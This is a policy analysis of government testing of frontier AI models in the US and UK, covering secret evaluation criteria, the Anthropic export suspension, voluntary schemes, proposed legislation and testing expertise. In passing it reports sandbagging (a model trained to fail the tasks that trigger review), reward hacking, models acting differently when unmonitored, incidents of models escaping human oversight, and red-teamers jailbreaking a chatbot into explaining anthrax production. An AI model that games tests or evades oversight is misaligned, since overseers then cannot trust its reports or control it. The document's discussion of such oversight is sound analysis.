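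By 15 September the science office had produced 132 pages, nearly all blanked out. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, Marcus (2026) found little in them except that the office's director, Michael Kratsios, and the US chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, were involved in the discussions. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request and reached an agreement with the government. But at the end of October the government refused to hand over the key documents, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

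The government's refusal included an index of the withheld records. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), a small news site's summary of the letter and index, counted 30 records totalling 60 pages. One is the framework itself, a seven-page Word document dated 31 July. Another is a seven-page draft executive order dated 24 May, three days after the cancelled ceremony. It is the only record the government offered in answer to the question about legal authority. The other 28 records (46 pages) are messages to AI companies specifying which trusted partners could get early access to a covered model.

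Those messages start on 25 June, five weeks before the date on the framework, so officials were already clearing partners while still writing the rules. This matches Protect Democracy's account that OpenAI agreed in late June to limit its new models to partners the government had vetted. The government said it withheld the messages partly because the partner lists come from confidential customer lists. Developers therefore seem to propose organisations they already sell to, and officials approve them. A hospital or utility that isn't a customer of a leading AI company may have little chance of becoming a trusted partner.

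The government's legal grounds for withholding the framework do not fit well with what officials did in August. The government claims the national security exemption, which covers only properly classified information. But the order classifies the benchmarking, not the framework, and the White House official who defended keeping the framework private had implied that it was unclassified. Officials may have classified all or part of it since, or the official may have been imprecise. The government also relies on an exemption that largely protects internal advice, although it had shown the framework to outside companies. That exemption also covers presidential communications, so the claim could still succeed. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on any of this by 6 November.

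The newest developments concern a separate, non-binding accord. *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026) reports that on 3 December the leaders of the administration's AI task force and of the AI companies set deadlines for four goals in the accord. The deadline for hiring outside safety auditors is the end of December. The accord is apparently the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, the pact on audits and internal controls that Duball reported in September. It doesn't require the White House to publish the framework.

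### Should the criteria be secret?

Secrecy is easiest to justify for the benchmark. Published tasks can end up in training data and inflate a model's score. A developer that wanted to avoid review could also train its model to fail those tasks while keeping the underlying skill. Attackers would learn from the tasks which kinds of attack the government is watching for, and from a published threshold roughly how capable a model can be and still reach the market unexamined.

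Secrecy gives much less protection against developers. The framework lets them ask whether a model under development is covered, and each answer reveals something about the threshold. Suppose a developer has saved 1,000 versions of a model during training, in order of increasing skill. It could find, in ten questions, the version at which the answer changes by asking about the middle version and then repeatedly halving the remaining range. Officials would surely notice such an obvious search, but even three questions would narrow the range to about an eighth of the versions.

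The main objection to secret criteria is that outsiders cannot check them. If the NSA assessed a dozen models in a year and designated none, the public could not tell whether the models were harmless, the tests weak or the threshold too high. Officials could also change the threshold to spare a favoured company. Frazier and Rozenshtein raised a similar worry about the May draft. They thought a classified benchmark, combined with a say in choosing partners, let officials pick winners and losers, and that those left out might be less prepared for new attacks. They still considered these drawbacks acceptable, given the threat from models that are good at hacking. Protect Democracy's lead lawyer, Deana El-Mallawany, was harsher, telling Marcus that secrecy was "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse".

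In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, published on Protect Democracy's website, Allen (2026) went further, writing that the executive branch now chooses which companies can release their products. Section 3 gives it no such power, although the suspension of Anthropic's models shows why people worry. The group's more practical argument is that some people have to make decisions without seeing the rules. Its court filing mentions California legislators who were voting on their own AI standards, and independent evaluators studying the same weaknesses as the government.

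These objections come from across the political spectrum. More than two dozen organisations asked the White House in September to publish the framework, Semafor reported. The signatories of Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) include Public Citizen, a consumer group that usually wants more regulation, and the R Street Institute, a think tank that usually wants less. A commentary from the libertarian Cato Institute (2026) argued that the approach violates the rule of law.

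Critics also argue that secrecy favours the companies that have read the rules. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, noted that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. The leading companies, by contrast, had sent back edits to a draft. A company that knows about the limits on staff access can plan its launch around them, while a newcomer might learn of them a month before its own launch. Still, the advantage is probably modest so far. Many smaller companies have no model advanced enough to be covered, and even the invited companies have no copy of the final text, because officials did not let them scan or photograph it. According to Axios, they are essentially working from memory.

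The benchmark needs more secrecy than the framework. Cooley contrasts the classified American process with the EU's AI Act, whose criteria for classifying risk are public. One criterion is the amount of computing used in training. Publishing that number does little harm, because a model cannot memorise it, but it is only a rough guide to what the model can do. The NSA's tasks measure ability more directly, but they would lose their value if they leaked. The NSA could keep the tasks classified and still describe the threshold in general terms, for example as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in common software without human help.

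A group of senators proposed a similar division in August. Their *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026) asked the administration for an unclassified account of its process and standards, with a classified annex if necessary. That seems the better approach. The names of trusted partners may need protection for a while, because they would show an attacker where to look for an unreleased model. There is little need to protect the rules on staff access or the legal basis for the scheme, and publishing them would also give a copy to the companies that now follow the framework from memory.

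## How voluntary the schemes are

Companies that follow the White House framework do so voluntarily, but "voluntarily" can mean several things. In the weakest sense, no law requires a company to join. In a stronger sense, the company can also leave or refuse a particular test without the government penalising it. In the strongest sense, the company also faces no practical pressure and can decide purely on the merits.

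The American and British schemes are both voluntary in the weakest sense, which is that neither legally requires companies to take part. Executive Order 14409 disclaims any licensing requirement, and the British memorandum with Google is not legally binding. The documents are less useful for judging whether companies face penalties or pressure, which usually come from powers unrelated to testing. Two episodes in 2026 provide better evidence of that.

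### The suspension of Anthropic's models

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, its most advanced models, in June 2026. Three days later, on 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Lutnick ordered Anthropic to suspend exports of both models and to stop foreign nationals from using them, whether they lived in the United States or abroad, according to Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models*. Anthropic then disabled the models for everyone, according to Reuters' *Anthropic disables most advanced AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026), and said it had no other way to comply, presumably because it cannot check each user's nationality.

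A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The government did not publish it, so most of what is known about the reasons comes from Anthropic. The company said officials were worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, but had given it only "verbal evidence" of a narrow one. Anthropic objected that this was no reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people, according to Dey, Dastin and Thomas of Reuters. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who runs a research centre at Georgetown University, said developers cannot fully fix jailbreaks and that OpenAI's and Google's models could probably do similar things. The order did not apply to OpenAI's leading models, even though they had shown comparable capabilities,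 according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026).

The directive's legal basis is also partly guesswork. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely source. Under that act, the Commerce Department can privately "inform" a company that it needs an export licence for an activity that may involve the development of weapons of mass destruction. The department has used such letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, usually naming particular buyers. A letter covering every foreign national had no precedent. If this reading is right, the government did not need a testing agreement or a test result to take two models off the market.

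Some observers suspected that the government was using the June order to target Anthropic. According to Dey and colleagues, the company had refused earlier in the year to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had responded by putting it on a supply-chain blacklist. The suspicion is reasonable but unproven. Leaving out OpenAI is hard to justify on technical grounds, but officials rushing to respond to one reported flaw might also have acted against only one company.

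Neither measure was a penalty for leaving a testing agreement. Anthropic had been in one since 2024, and the agreement did not protect it. The blacklisting still matters to any developer thinking of leaving, because it shows that this government is willing to punish a company for refusing a request.

OpenAI put limits on its new models that summer, including GPT-5.6, after discussions with the administration, according to MeriTalk's account of the senators' August letter. *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from Senator Gillibrand's office, presented the letter as a demand for answers about unpredictable oversight. The senators warned that foreign customers might switch to Chinese models if a "black-box" process could cut off American ones without notice, or if it made American companies too cautious. OpenAI may have had good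 reasons of its own for the limits, but it made the decision under some pressure, having just seen a competitor lose its two best products.

### Washington's request about the British institute

In July 2026, the administration and AI companies were already discussing access for foreign governments. They were negotiating voluntary standards on issues including who would get new models in the United States and abroad, according to *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026).

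In September the White House asked developers including OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until the United States had reviewed them. It wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before companies shared them with partners, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes a blunter reason, "Because they're American companies". President Trump had also said that "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026).

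The security argument is somewhat persuasive, since a government may reasonably want to know what a model can do to its own networks before another country gets access to the model. But testing second can leave AISI with little or no time. Suppose a developer allows 40 days between finishing a model and releasing it. If American testers take the full 30 days that the executive order permits, AISI has ten days. If the developer allows only 30 days, AISI has no time to test the model before release.

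The companies did not object, according to a Politico report that Kommersant cites, and Anthropic restricted AISI's access to its new Claude Mythos 5.1. AISI's collaborations with both companies were voluntary, so it could not insist on access.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision. According to Reuters' account in the Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), developers could now share models early with Britain "without running afoul of" the administration. If companies needed that assurance, they had not been free to choose whether to share their models. Neither the administration nor the two companies immediately commented, so the account of the reversal relies on the Telegraph's reporting alone.

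This episode also shows that Britain's AISI depends on the goodwill of the developers and, because the leading ones are American, of the US government. A British law requiring access would give AISI a firmer right to test models, at least those that companies want to sell in Britain, but it could also expose those companies to conflicting demands from the two governments.

### Why companies join

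Even without pressure, a developer has good reasons to join. It gets expert testing at public expense, and the Congressional Research Service says that taking part may bring closer collaboration on security with defence and civilian agencies, which are also potential customers. A clause in the British memorandum is meant to keep testing separate from purchasing, but officials can still remember which companies were helpful.

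Reputation matters more as more companies join. The law firm Ropes & Gray warned that voluntary frameworks with broad participation tend to become "de facto standards of care", so companies that stay out may face informal pressure. A standard of care is the level of caution a court expects of a sensible company. If a model helped someone attack a hospital, the victims' lawyers would surely ask why the developer had skipped a review that all its main competitors accepted.

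The Anthropic suspension gave developers another reason to cooperate with testing, but also a reason to hold back. A developer might show its models to the government early to avoid a surprise three days after launch. Or it might show as little as possible, because whatever the testers find could prompt an export-control letter. The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress consider how the suspension affects companies' compliance. Early disclosure would be more attractive if the government assured developers that it would raise its concerns during the review and not after release, but section 3 of the order provides no such assurance.

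Companies may also hope to head off regulation, as chemical companies did with their voluntary programme Responsible Care. Trump and the companies' leaders signed the pact on audits and internal controls on 29 September 2026 (CBS News, *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*, 2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The same day, a Republican senator blocked an AI safety bill. Opponents of legislation can cite the signed pact, though the timing doesn't prove that it weakened support for the bill.

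### Why companies may stay out

The most obvious drawback of joining is delay. At the recent pace of releases, about two competing models would come out during a 30-day review. A developer with a lead of only a few weeks could lose most of it while waiting to release a finished model. The loss is often smaller, because government testers can work while the developer finishes its own safety tests and prepares the launch. It is greatest for a company whose model is ready to sell.

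This creates a collective action problem. Every developer might accept a month's delay if its competitors did the same, and still refuse to go first. A voluntary scheme cannot guarantee that the others will wait, but a legal duty can, at least for companies subject to the law.

Trade secrets are another worry. Ropes & Gray noted in June that the order mentioned protections for intellectual property but left the details for negotiation, and it advised developers to study the protections before joining. The firm also said foreign developers might have to explain to their own governments why they had submitted a model to an American intelligence agency. AISI might find it easier to recruit them because it is not an intelligence agency.

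### Missed tests and late reports

*OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit a model to AISI for the second time in a month. This is the clearest recent case of a developer skipping a government test. The White House's request helps explain the second refusal. If the first refusal came before that request, it was the company's own choice, which makes it better evidence of how far AISI can rely on voluntary access. Neither refusal clearly broke a promise, because the public terms of AISI's work with Anthropic do not commit the company to submitting every model.

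In July 2023, Google was one of seven companies that promised the Biden White House they would publish a report with each significant new model. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 but published the model card, a short document on the model's abilities and tests, about three weeks later. Google said the first release had been experimental. This is a weak excuse because the public was already using the model, although a report three weeks late is much better than none.

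These failures are modest and do not show that developers routinely break their word. But the promises are loose enough that a company can often do less than people expected without technically breaking them, for example by calling a release "experimental".

### The argument over a legal duty

In September 2026, a coalition including Consumer Reports, Common Cause and Public Citizen asked Senate leaders for binding standards, set by the government rather than the companies, and mandatory, independent audits. In a letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), the coalition argued that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". Its strongest evidence was that AI models had escaped human oversight in a run of incidents that summer, when voluntary commitments were already in place.

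While a 2025 Senate bill for mandatory testing was pending, Biometric Update reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had urged Congress to require developers to disclose their testing methods and publish plans for reducing risk before release. He had not endorsed the bill, and requiring companies to disclose their tests is much less demanding than requiring them to let the government run tests.

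A law could require developers to provide access to their models and let an agency set and update the tests. This would meet opponents' reasonable objection that legislation is too slow for a technology that changes every few months, and that a test written into law this year might measure the wrong danger next year.

They also argue that the companies understand the technology better than officials do. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, has mocked the idea that AI engineers need bureaucrats' "best practices" to build AI responsibly, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. He is right that the companies have much of the expertise, but they also have an interest in releasing their models early.

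The most serious reply is that an official who can block a release can also use that power politically, by delaying a critic's model or speeding up a friend's. Anyone who suspects the government singled out Anthropic in June has reason to worry about giving officials formal power to approve models.

But that suspension happened under a voluntary scheme. Just Security observed that without broader safety regulation, the Commerce Department may have no option but to issue one-off, private directives. A statute could at least require published criteria, a deadline for decisions and a right of appeal. On balance, the Anthropic case seems to support passing a law, provided it also limits the existing powers. If Congress made testing mandatory but left the export-control letters as they are, officials would know more about each model and keep the same discretion.

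### What existing laws and bills require

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a report with each new frontier model, but it does not require government testing. Each company writes its own framework, and the state can fine it for not following what it has published.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, explains that the law aims first to produce evidence. Acting too early could entrench ineffective rules, while waiting could leave the public exposed. The law therefore lets companies design their own safety practices and gives government bodies the power to verify their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

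The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave, and to reduce any serious risks. Developers can do this work themselves and need no approval before release. The European Commission can also evaluate a model, demand that a developer restrict or recall it, and impose fines. The EU's code of practice offers one way of complying. A company may decline to sign the code, as Meta did in 2025, but it must still obey the act.

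The bill blocked in the US Senate on 29 September 2026 was the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026. Its sponsor, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, a procedure that fails if a single senator objects. Cruz objected, according to *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026). The bill never came to a vote, so its failure is weak evidence of how many senators supported it.

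In July Warner had introduced a separate bill, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, which would make review mandatory. (Its terms may differ from those of the bill that Cruz blocked.) Developers would have to give the NSA a frontier model's weights and details of how it runs at least 21 days before putting it on the market, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026). Fines for not complying would start at $100,000 for each day the model stayed available. A year of minimum fines would total $36.5 million, which a leading developer could easily afford, so the bill would deter such a developer only if courts or officials imposed larger fines.

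The NSA could not stop the release or force the developer to fix any problems it found. The law firm King & Spalding describes this arrangement as a mandatory checkpoint without formal licensing. It would cover companies that decline to take part in voluntary testing, and it would give officials less scope for favouritism than a licence would. The demand for model weights is harder to defend because they could be stolen.

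Other drafts put more weight on liability and audits. Senate negotiators were considering a draft that would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Those talks had stalled by 29 September (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). A bipartisan House draft would require safety reports before release and audits by organisations that CAISI licenses, with penalties of $1 million per violation. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* noted industry complaints about an "aggressive auditing regime".

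| Law or proposal | Status | Main duty on developers | Can the government stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | In force | None; review is voluntary | Not under section 3 |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Publish a risk framework and a report with each new frontier model | No |
| EU AI Act | In force | Evaluate the most capable models and reduce serious risks | No approval needed in advance, but the Commission can demand restriction or recall |
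| Warner's July 2026 bill | Introduced | Give the NSA the weights at least 21 days ahead | No |
| Senate negotiators' draft | Talks stalled in September 2026 | Duty of care | Yes |

The administration has become less consistent in favoring voluntary rules. Trump has repeatedly dismissed calls for binding safety requirements, but on 9 October his AI task force said developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times.

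## Who should test, and with what expertise

An agreement or a law can give a government access to a model, but the government also needs people who know how to test it. Those people are scarce, and many of them work for the companies whose models need testing. The organisations that could test models differ in their expertise and in whom they depend on.

### The skills a test needs

Elicitation is largely machine-learning engineering. Engineers build and adjust scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it use tools and work through long tasks. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, points out that evaluators must also read through hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to check whether it solved a problem by brute force or failed because the question was faulty.

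Engineers also attack safeguards. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four AISI experts who got a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax by sending it thousands of automated prompts. The same team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model.

Cyber tests need people who have broken into networks. They build the practice networks and can judge whether an attack that works there would work against a defended target. One of AISI's tests is a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would usually take a skilled hacker 20 hours. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI completed it much faster, but the comparison means little without a reliable estimate of how long a person takes.

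Biologists and chemists have to judge whether a model's answer is correct and whether it would help anyone. An engineer may not notice that a toxin recipe has one wrong step that makes it useless. CAISI's chemistry and biology team also tests specialised models that predict and design biological molecules, according to NIST's *Careers at CAISI*. IFP expects CAISI to develop tests on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons with other agencies that already employ the specialists, such as the Department of Energy.

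Alignment testing examines whether a model pursues the goals its developers and users intend, including when it detects no monitoring. Testers have to invent situations that the model won't recognise as tests. AISI studies whether models recognise tests and change their behaviour. None of CAISI's six teams focuses mainly on alignment. The closest is the agent security team, which covers reward hacking (cheating to get a high score).

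Statisticians decide how many attempts a test needs and whether a difference between two scores could be due to chance. They also check whether a benchmark measures what its name suggests.

Some testers need a security clearance too, because the questions themselves can be secret. This shrinks the pool of candidates. CAISI employs only US citizens. AISI can sometimes hire people of other nationalities, and the leader of its red team, Xander Davies, is an American. But its August 2026 job advertisement, *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, requires a clearance for which applicants should normally have lived in Britain for five years.

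### Staff, budgets and pay

AISI has more than 100 technical staff and has tested over 30 advanced models, according to DSIT's annual report for 2025 to 2026. Its interim director was previously chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford, according to AISI.

The published figures for AISI's funding look inconsistent, probably because they cover different periods. The New York Times gives a total of £360 million. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported £240 million from the government's June 2025 settlement. Over four years, that would be £60 million (about $80 million) a year, which fits the eight-to-one ratio to CAISI's $10 million that ABC News reported. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the ratio at almost six to one, but it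 counts a loan that raises CAISI's funds to about $15 million this year.

Transformer also reports that AISI has more than three times CAISI's staff. If Transformer was counting the same hundred or so people at AISI, CAISI has about 30. An estimate from the budget gives a similar number. IFP assumes a typical salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale, and a cost of about $350,000 per person including overheads. At that rate, $10 million pays for 28 people and leaves nothing for computing.

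IFP estimates that CAISI would need $26 million a year to do a minimal version of its job and $84 million to do everything the administration's AI Action Plan assigns to it. The president requested $27 million for 2027. According to FedScoop, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, proposed in July 2026 to raise the figure for CAISI in a House bill to $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because he said nobody could yet know exactly what CAISI would need. The committee's senior Democrat said she would have supported it.

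IFP also calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year on testing if it devoted the same share of its government budget to it as Britain does. This figure is a poor guide to what CAISI needs, because testing a model costs about the same regardless of the size of the government.

Pay is a harder problem than the size of the budget. AISI's advertisement lists salaries from £65,000 to £145,000. At the top level, nearly half of that is a "technical allowance" on top of a civil service salary of £74,605, so the institute already pays its most senior staff far more than the normal scale. The maximum is worth about $195,000, nearly the same as the American figure. The New York Times found that many of AISI's staff had turned down multimillion-dollar packages from AI companies. One $2 million package would pay ten of them at the top rate. IFP argues that CAISI must pay senior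 researchers above the ordinary federal cap, which the law allows in some cases.

Both governments therefore rely on people willing to earn far less for a while, an arrangement some at AISI call a "tour of duty". These recruits are probably committed to the work, but when they leave, the obvious next employer is a company whose models they have been judging.

Transformer describes CAISI's staff as some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. Yet it found that the documents OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published with its Fable and Mythos models list several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISI. The difference in staff between the two bodies may explain this, although CAISI could also have reported flaws that the companies did not publish.

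### The NSA's two roles

The NSA is a natural choice for cyber testing because it has skilled hackers with clearances and secure computers. Budd (2026), a Republican senator from North Carolina, praised the NSA's "world-class cybersecurity expertise" in a letter to the White House, though he was defending CAISI and wanted the two to work together. Hacking skill is less useful for judging a model's biological capabilities or its honesty, but this limitation matters less while the executive order's threshold covers only cyber capabilities.

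The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a policy paper by Mingyan Liu, objects that the NSA both sets the standard for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it. Nobody outside the process has both the expertise and the access to catch a mistake. If the NSA's staff calibrated the threshold with weak scaffolding and then used the same scaffolding to test a new model, the model would score too low, and only the people who chose the method could notice. A second team with its own tools would get a higher score, and the discrepancy would prompt questions.

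The objection slightly overstates the NSA's formal role if its director decides only on individual models, which is also how the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) reads the order. But the Treasury is unlikely to overrule the NSA on a question about hacking, so the objection mostly holds in practice.

Liu's remedy is to bring in federally funded research and development centres. These are organisations that universities or non-profit companies run for the government under long-term agreements, usually to provide expertise that agencies struggle to keep in-house. She suggests four:

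- MITRE's National Security Engineering Center
- the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing
- MIT's Lincoln Laboratory
- Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute

The Defense Department would designate qualified centres as assessors, and federal officials with clearances would still make the final decision. FedRAMP, the government's programme for approving cloud-computing services, divides the work similarly.

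The centres' agreements restrict outside work, so they do not depend on fees from the developers they would assess. The Federation of American Scientists concedes that another step between developers and the deciding agencies takes time and resources, but considers this manageable because the centres already have defence contracts, secure buildings and technical staff. The delay could still be a problem in a 30-day window. If setting up the model at the centre took five days and officials needed three more to review the centre's report, more than a quarter of the time would be gone.

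The centres are also less independent of the NSA than of AI developers. The paper counts their existing relationships with the agencies responsible for benchmarking as an advantage. Those relationships would speed up the work, but they also mean that a centre might have to tell an important client that its test was wrong. A research centre that answers to a different department would be a better check. The Federation of American Scientists' earlier proposal, *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*, recommended a new centre of this type for the Commerce Department. It argued that such a centre could recruit from the same pool as industry, which would help with pay, though it would hardly match offers in the millions.

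### The White House and CAISI

CAISI has had trouble keeping a director. Transformer reports that the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, in April 2026, and that the White House had him removed after four days, partly because of its hostility to Anthropic. ABC News described this as a firing. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, withdrew an earlier statement that Burns would leave CAISI, so Burns may have stayed in another role. Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, reports that Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months and that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head.

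The pause in CAISI's public reports came between those departures. Gizmodo described a fight inside the White House over who should review the most powerful models and how much the public should see. Budd asked the White House to let CAISI publish as much as possible, partly because its reports had exposed security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. CAISI's later assessments of two other Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, fit that reasoning. If CAISI publishes only on foreign models, American customers learn nothing from it about the models most of them use.

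In October Reuters, citing The Information, reported a plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, whom Commerce Secretary Lutnick had invited to help manage CAISI six months earlier. An unnamed White House official said poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown that CAISI's leaders needed to be closer to decisions on AI.

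The Associated Press then reported on 8 November that the White House had recently asked CAISI officials to report informally to one of its offices. It cited two former government officials, who asked for anonymity to protect current staff. The White House didn't answer specific questions about CAISI. In a statement, it pointed to the president's new Super Intelligence Force and to a report on AI risks that he had commissioned from his science advisers, and promised "continued U.S. leadership on SI". CAISI's careers page still describes it as reporting directly to NIST's director.

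The sources are anonymous, but the basic claim is probably right, because the October account came from inside the White House and describes much the same arrangement. Later that month, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and the president's "AI czar", was also to run the national cyber director's office temporarily, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office*. If the October plan went ahead, some of the civilian centre's leaders may now answer to the head of American intelligence.

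Critics told the Associated Press that officials might politicise decisions on matters such as bioweapons, or mute CAISI's findings to please the industry. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) had already argued in June that the administration's agency cuts and openness to outside interests undermined trust in its AI oversight. Nobody has shown that the White House changed a test result.

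Others think being closer to the president could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. The suspension of Anthropic's models in June gives this argument some support. CAISI appears to have tested one of the models days beforehand, and Fall was reportedly briefed on its technical capabilities, but the evaluations seem to have had little influence on the decision, according to Transformer. The outcome depended more on a struggle among people with access to the president, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, David Sacks and several business leaders.

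AISI is also close to political power. It is part of a government ministry, its chief technology officer advises the prime minister on AI, and its job advertisement promotes "direct lines to No. 10". It keeps much of its research private too. But it still publishes results that embarrass developers. The White House, by contrast, removed CAISI's director and restricted its reports within three months, which is better evidence of weak independence than an informal reporting line.

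CAISI's mission also gives it a reason to avoid announcing that an American model is dangerous. According to NIST, its tasks include opposing "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology and ensuring American "dominance" of international standards. Transformer reported that some members of Congress have discussed moving CAISI to the Department of Energy, War or State because the Commerce Department exists mainly to promote economic growth. Energy seems the most promising of these because it already has national security laboratories and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. The House bill that would establish CAISI in law calls for a study of moving it out of NIST. A statute would make the centre harder to abolish, but officials could still pressure its staff unless the law also protected the director and the right to publish.

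### Private evaluators and their affiliations

Third-party evaluators do not answer to the White House and can often hire faster than a government. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, distinguishes two of the jobs they can do for a developer: checking whether the developer carried out its own assessment properly and drew sound conclusions, and examining the model with independent methods. Checking the developer's assessment takes less technical skill and less access, but it may miss a danger that the developer's method was not designed to find.

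METR, one of the two groups that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, is the best-known evaluator in the current dispute. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider such groups too close to the top AI companies. Critics have also attacked people at METR for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. Many of its members worry about catastrophic risks from AI.

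One of the lead outside investigators of the break-in is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation, and an Anthropic employee left to work at METR. METR says that it takes no money from frontier developers and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had finished. AI companies and safety officials say that the field has always been small, and that people who have worked at leading developers are well suited to testing models.

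Critics suspect that someone who believes AI may cause a catastrophe might exaggerate a danger, and that someone with friends or family at a company might play one down. METR's reply addresses only the second suspicion. It is fairly persuasive on money but less so on the marriage, since people can have reasons to favour a company before they join its board. The investigation's critical findings about OpenAI's agents offer some reassurance. Exaggeration is easier to check, because if METR publishes its methods and transcripts, a sceptic can look for flaws without knowing the investigators' beliefs.

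Christiano's career shows how hard it would be to find testers with no ties to developers. He led alignment work at OpenAI, and Transformer still described him as CAISI's head of AI safety in July 2026. Two months later, Curi reported his new seat at OpenAI's foundation. Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining the institute. Rules on shares and job changes can reduce such conflicts, but barring everyone who has worked at a developer would exclude many of the people who know how to do the tests.

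Consulting firms have weaker ties to effective altruism. Curi names the defence contractor Booz Allen among many companies that evaluate AI systems for clients. Its head of AI, Eric Syphard, complained that many evaluations have a "performance-only view of the world" and leave out how often a model writes insecure code or how much its answers vary with the wording of a prompt. His firm sells evaluations, but these gaps are real. Accounting firms are used to checking records and verifying that a company followed its own rules. That experience suits the outside audits the leading developers promised in September better than tests of whether a model can help make a pathogen, for which most accounting firms would have to hire new staff. Both kinds of firm usually work for the companies they examine, which creates a conflict of interest.

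The White House prefers to rely on the developers. An official told Curi that the companies have the most expertise in AI and that "These people are not 12-year-olds." Elon Musk suggested that developers in the United States and China could review each other's models. Few people dispute the companies' expertise. Critics object that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework", as Rishi Sunak, who founded AISI as prime minister, told The New York Times.

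### How political pressure differs from company influence

A developer nearly always wants a test of its own model to be quick and the report to be mild. Politicians may want that too, but they may also want a harsh report on a company that has annoyed them. Political pressure can therefore bias a tester in either direction, and the direction can change after an election or a quarrel.

This makes political bias harder to detect from averages. Suppose a tester grades ten models for danger on a scale from one to five. If companies have influenced it to mark every model one grade too low, its average will be one grade below an honest tester's. If officials have it mark five models from a favoured company one grade too low and five from a disfavoured company one grade too high, its average will be right, and only a comparison between the companies would reveal the bias.

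Companies and politicians also have different means of influence. Companies can offer a testing body access and funding, or its staff future jobs, while politicians can dismiss its director, cut its budget or stop its reports. Rules against owning shares would not have kept Burns in his post, and concern about company ties gave the White House a respectable reason to remove him. A fixed term for the director and a legal right to publish would protect better against politicians, but would do little about testers who hope to work at a company such as OpenAI.

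Elected officials, unlike companies, also have a legitimate claim to direct a government agency. A president may reasonably decide which risks the government should study first, or what to do about a dangerous model. Officials do harm when they suppress or alter the technical findings that should inform these decisions, because voters and legislators then cannot judge the decisions.

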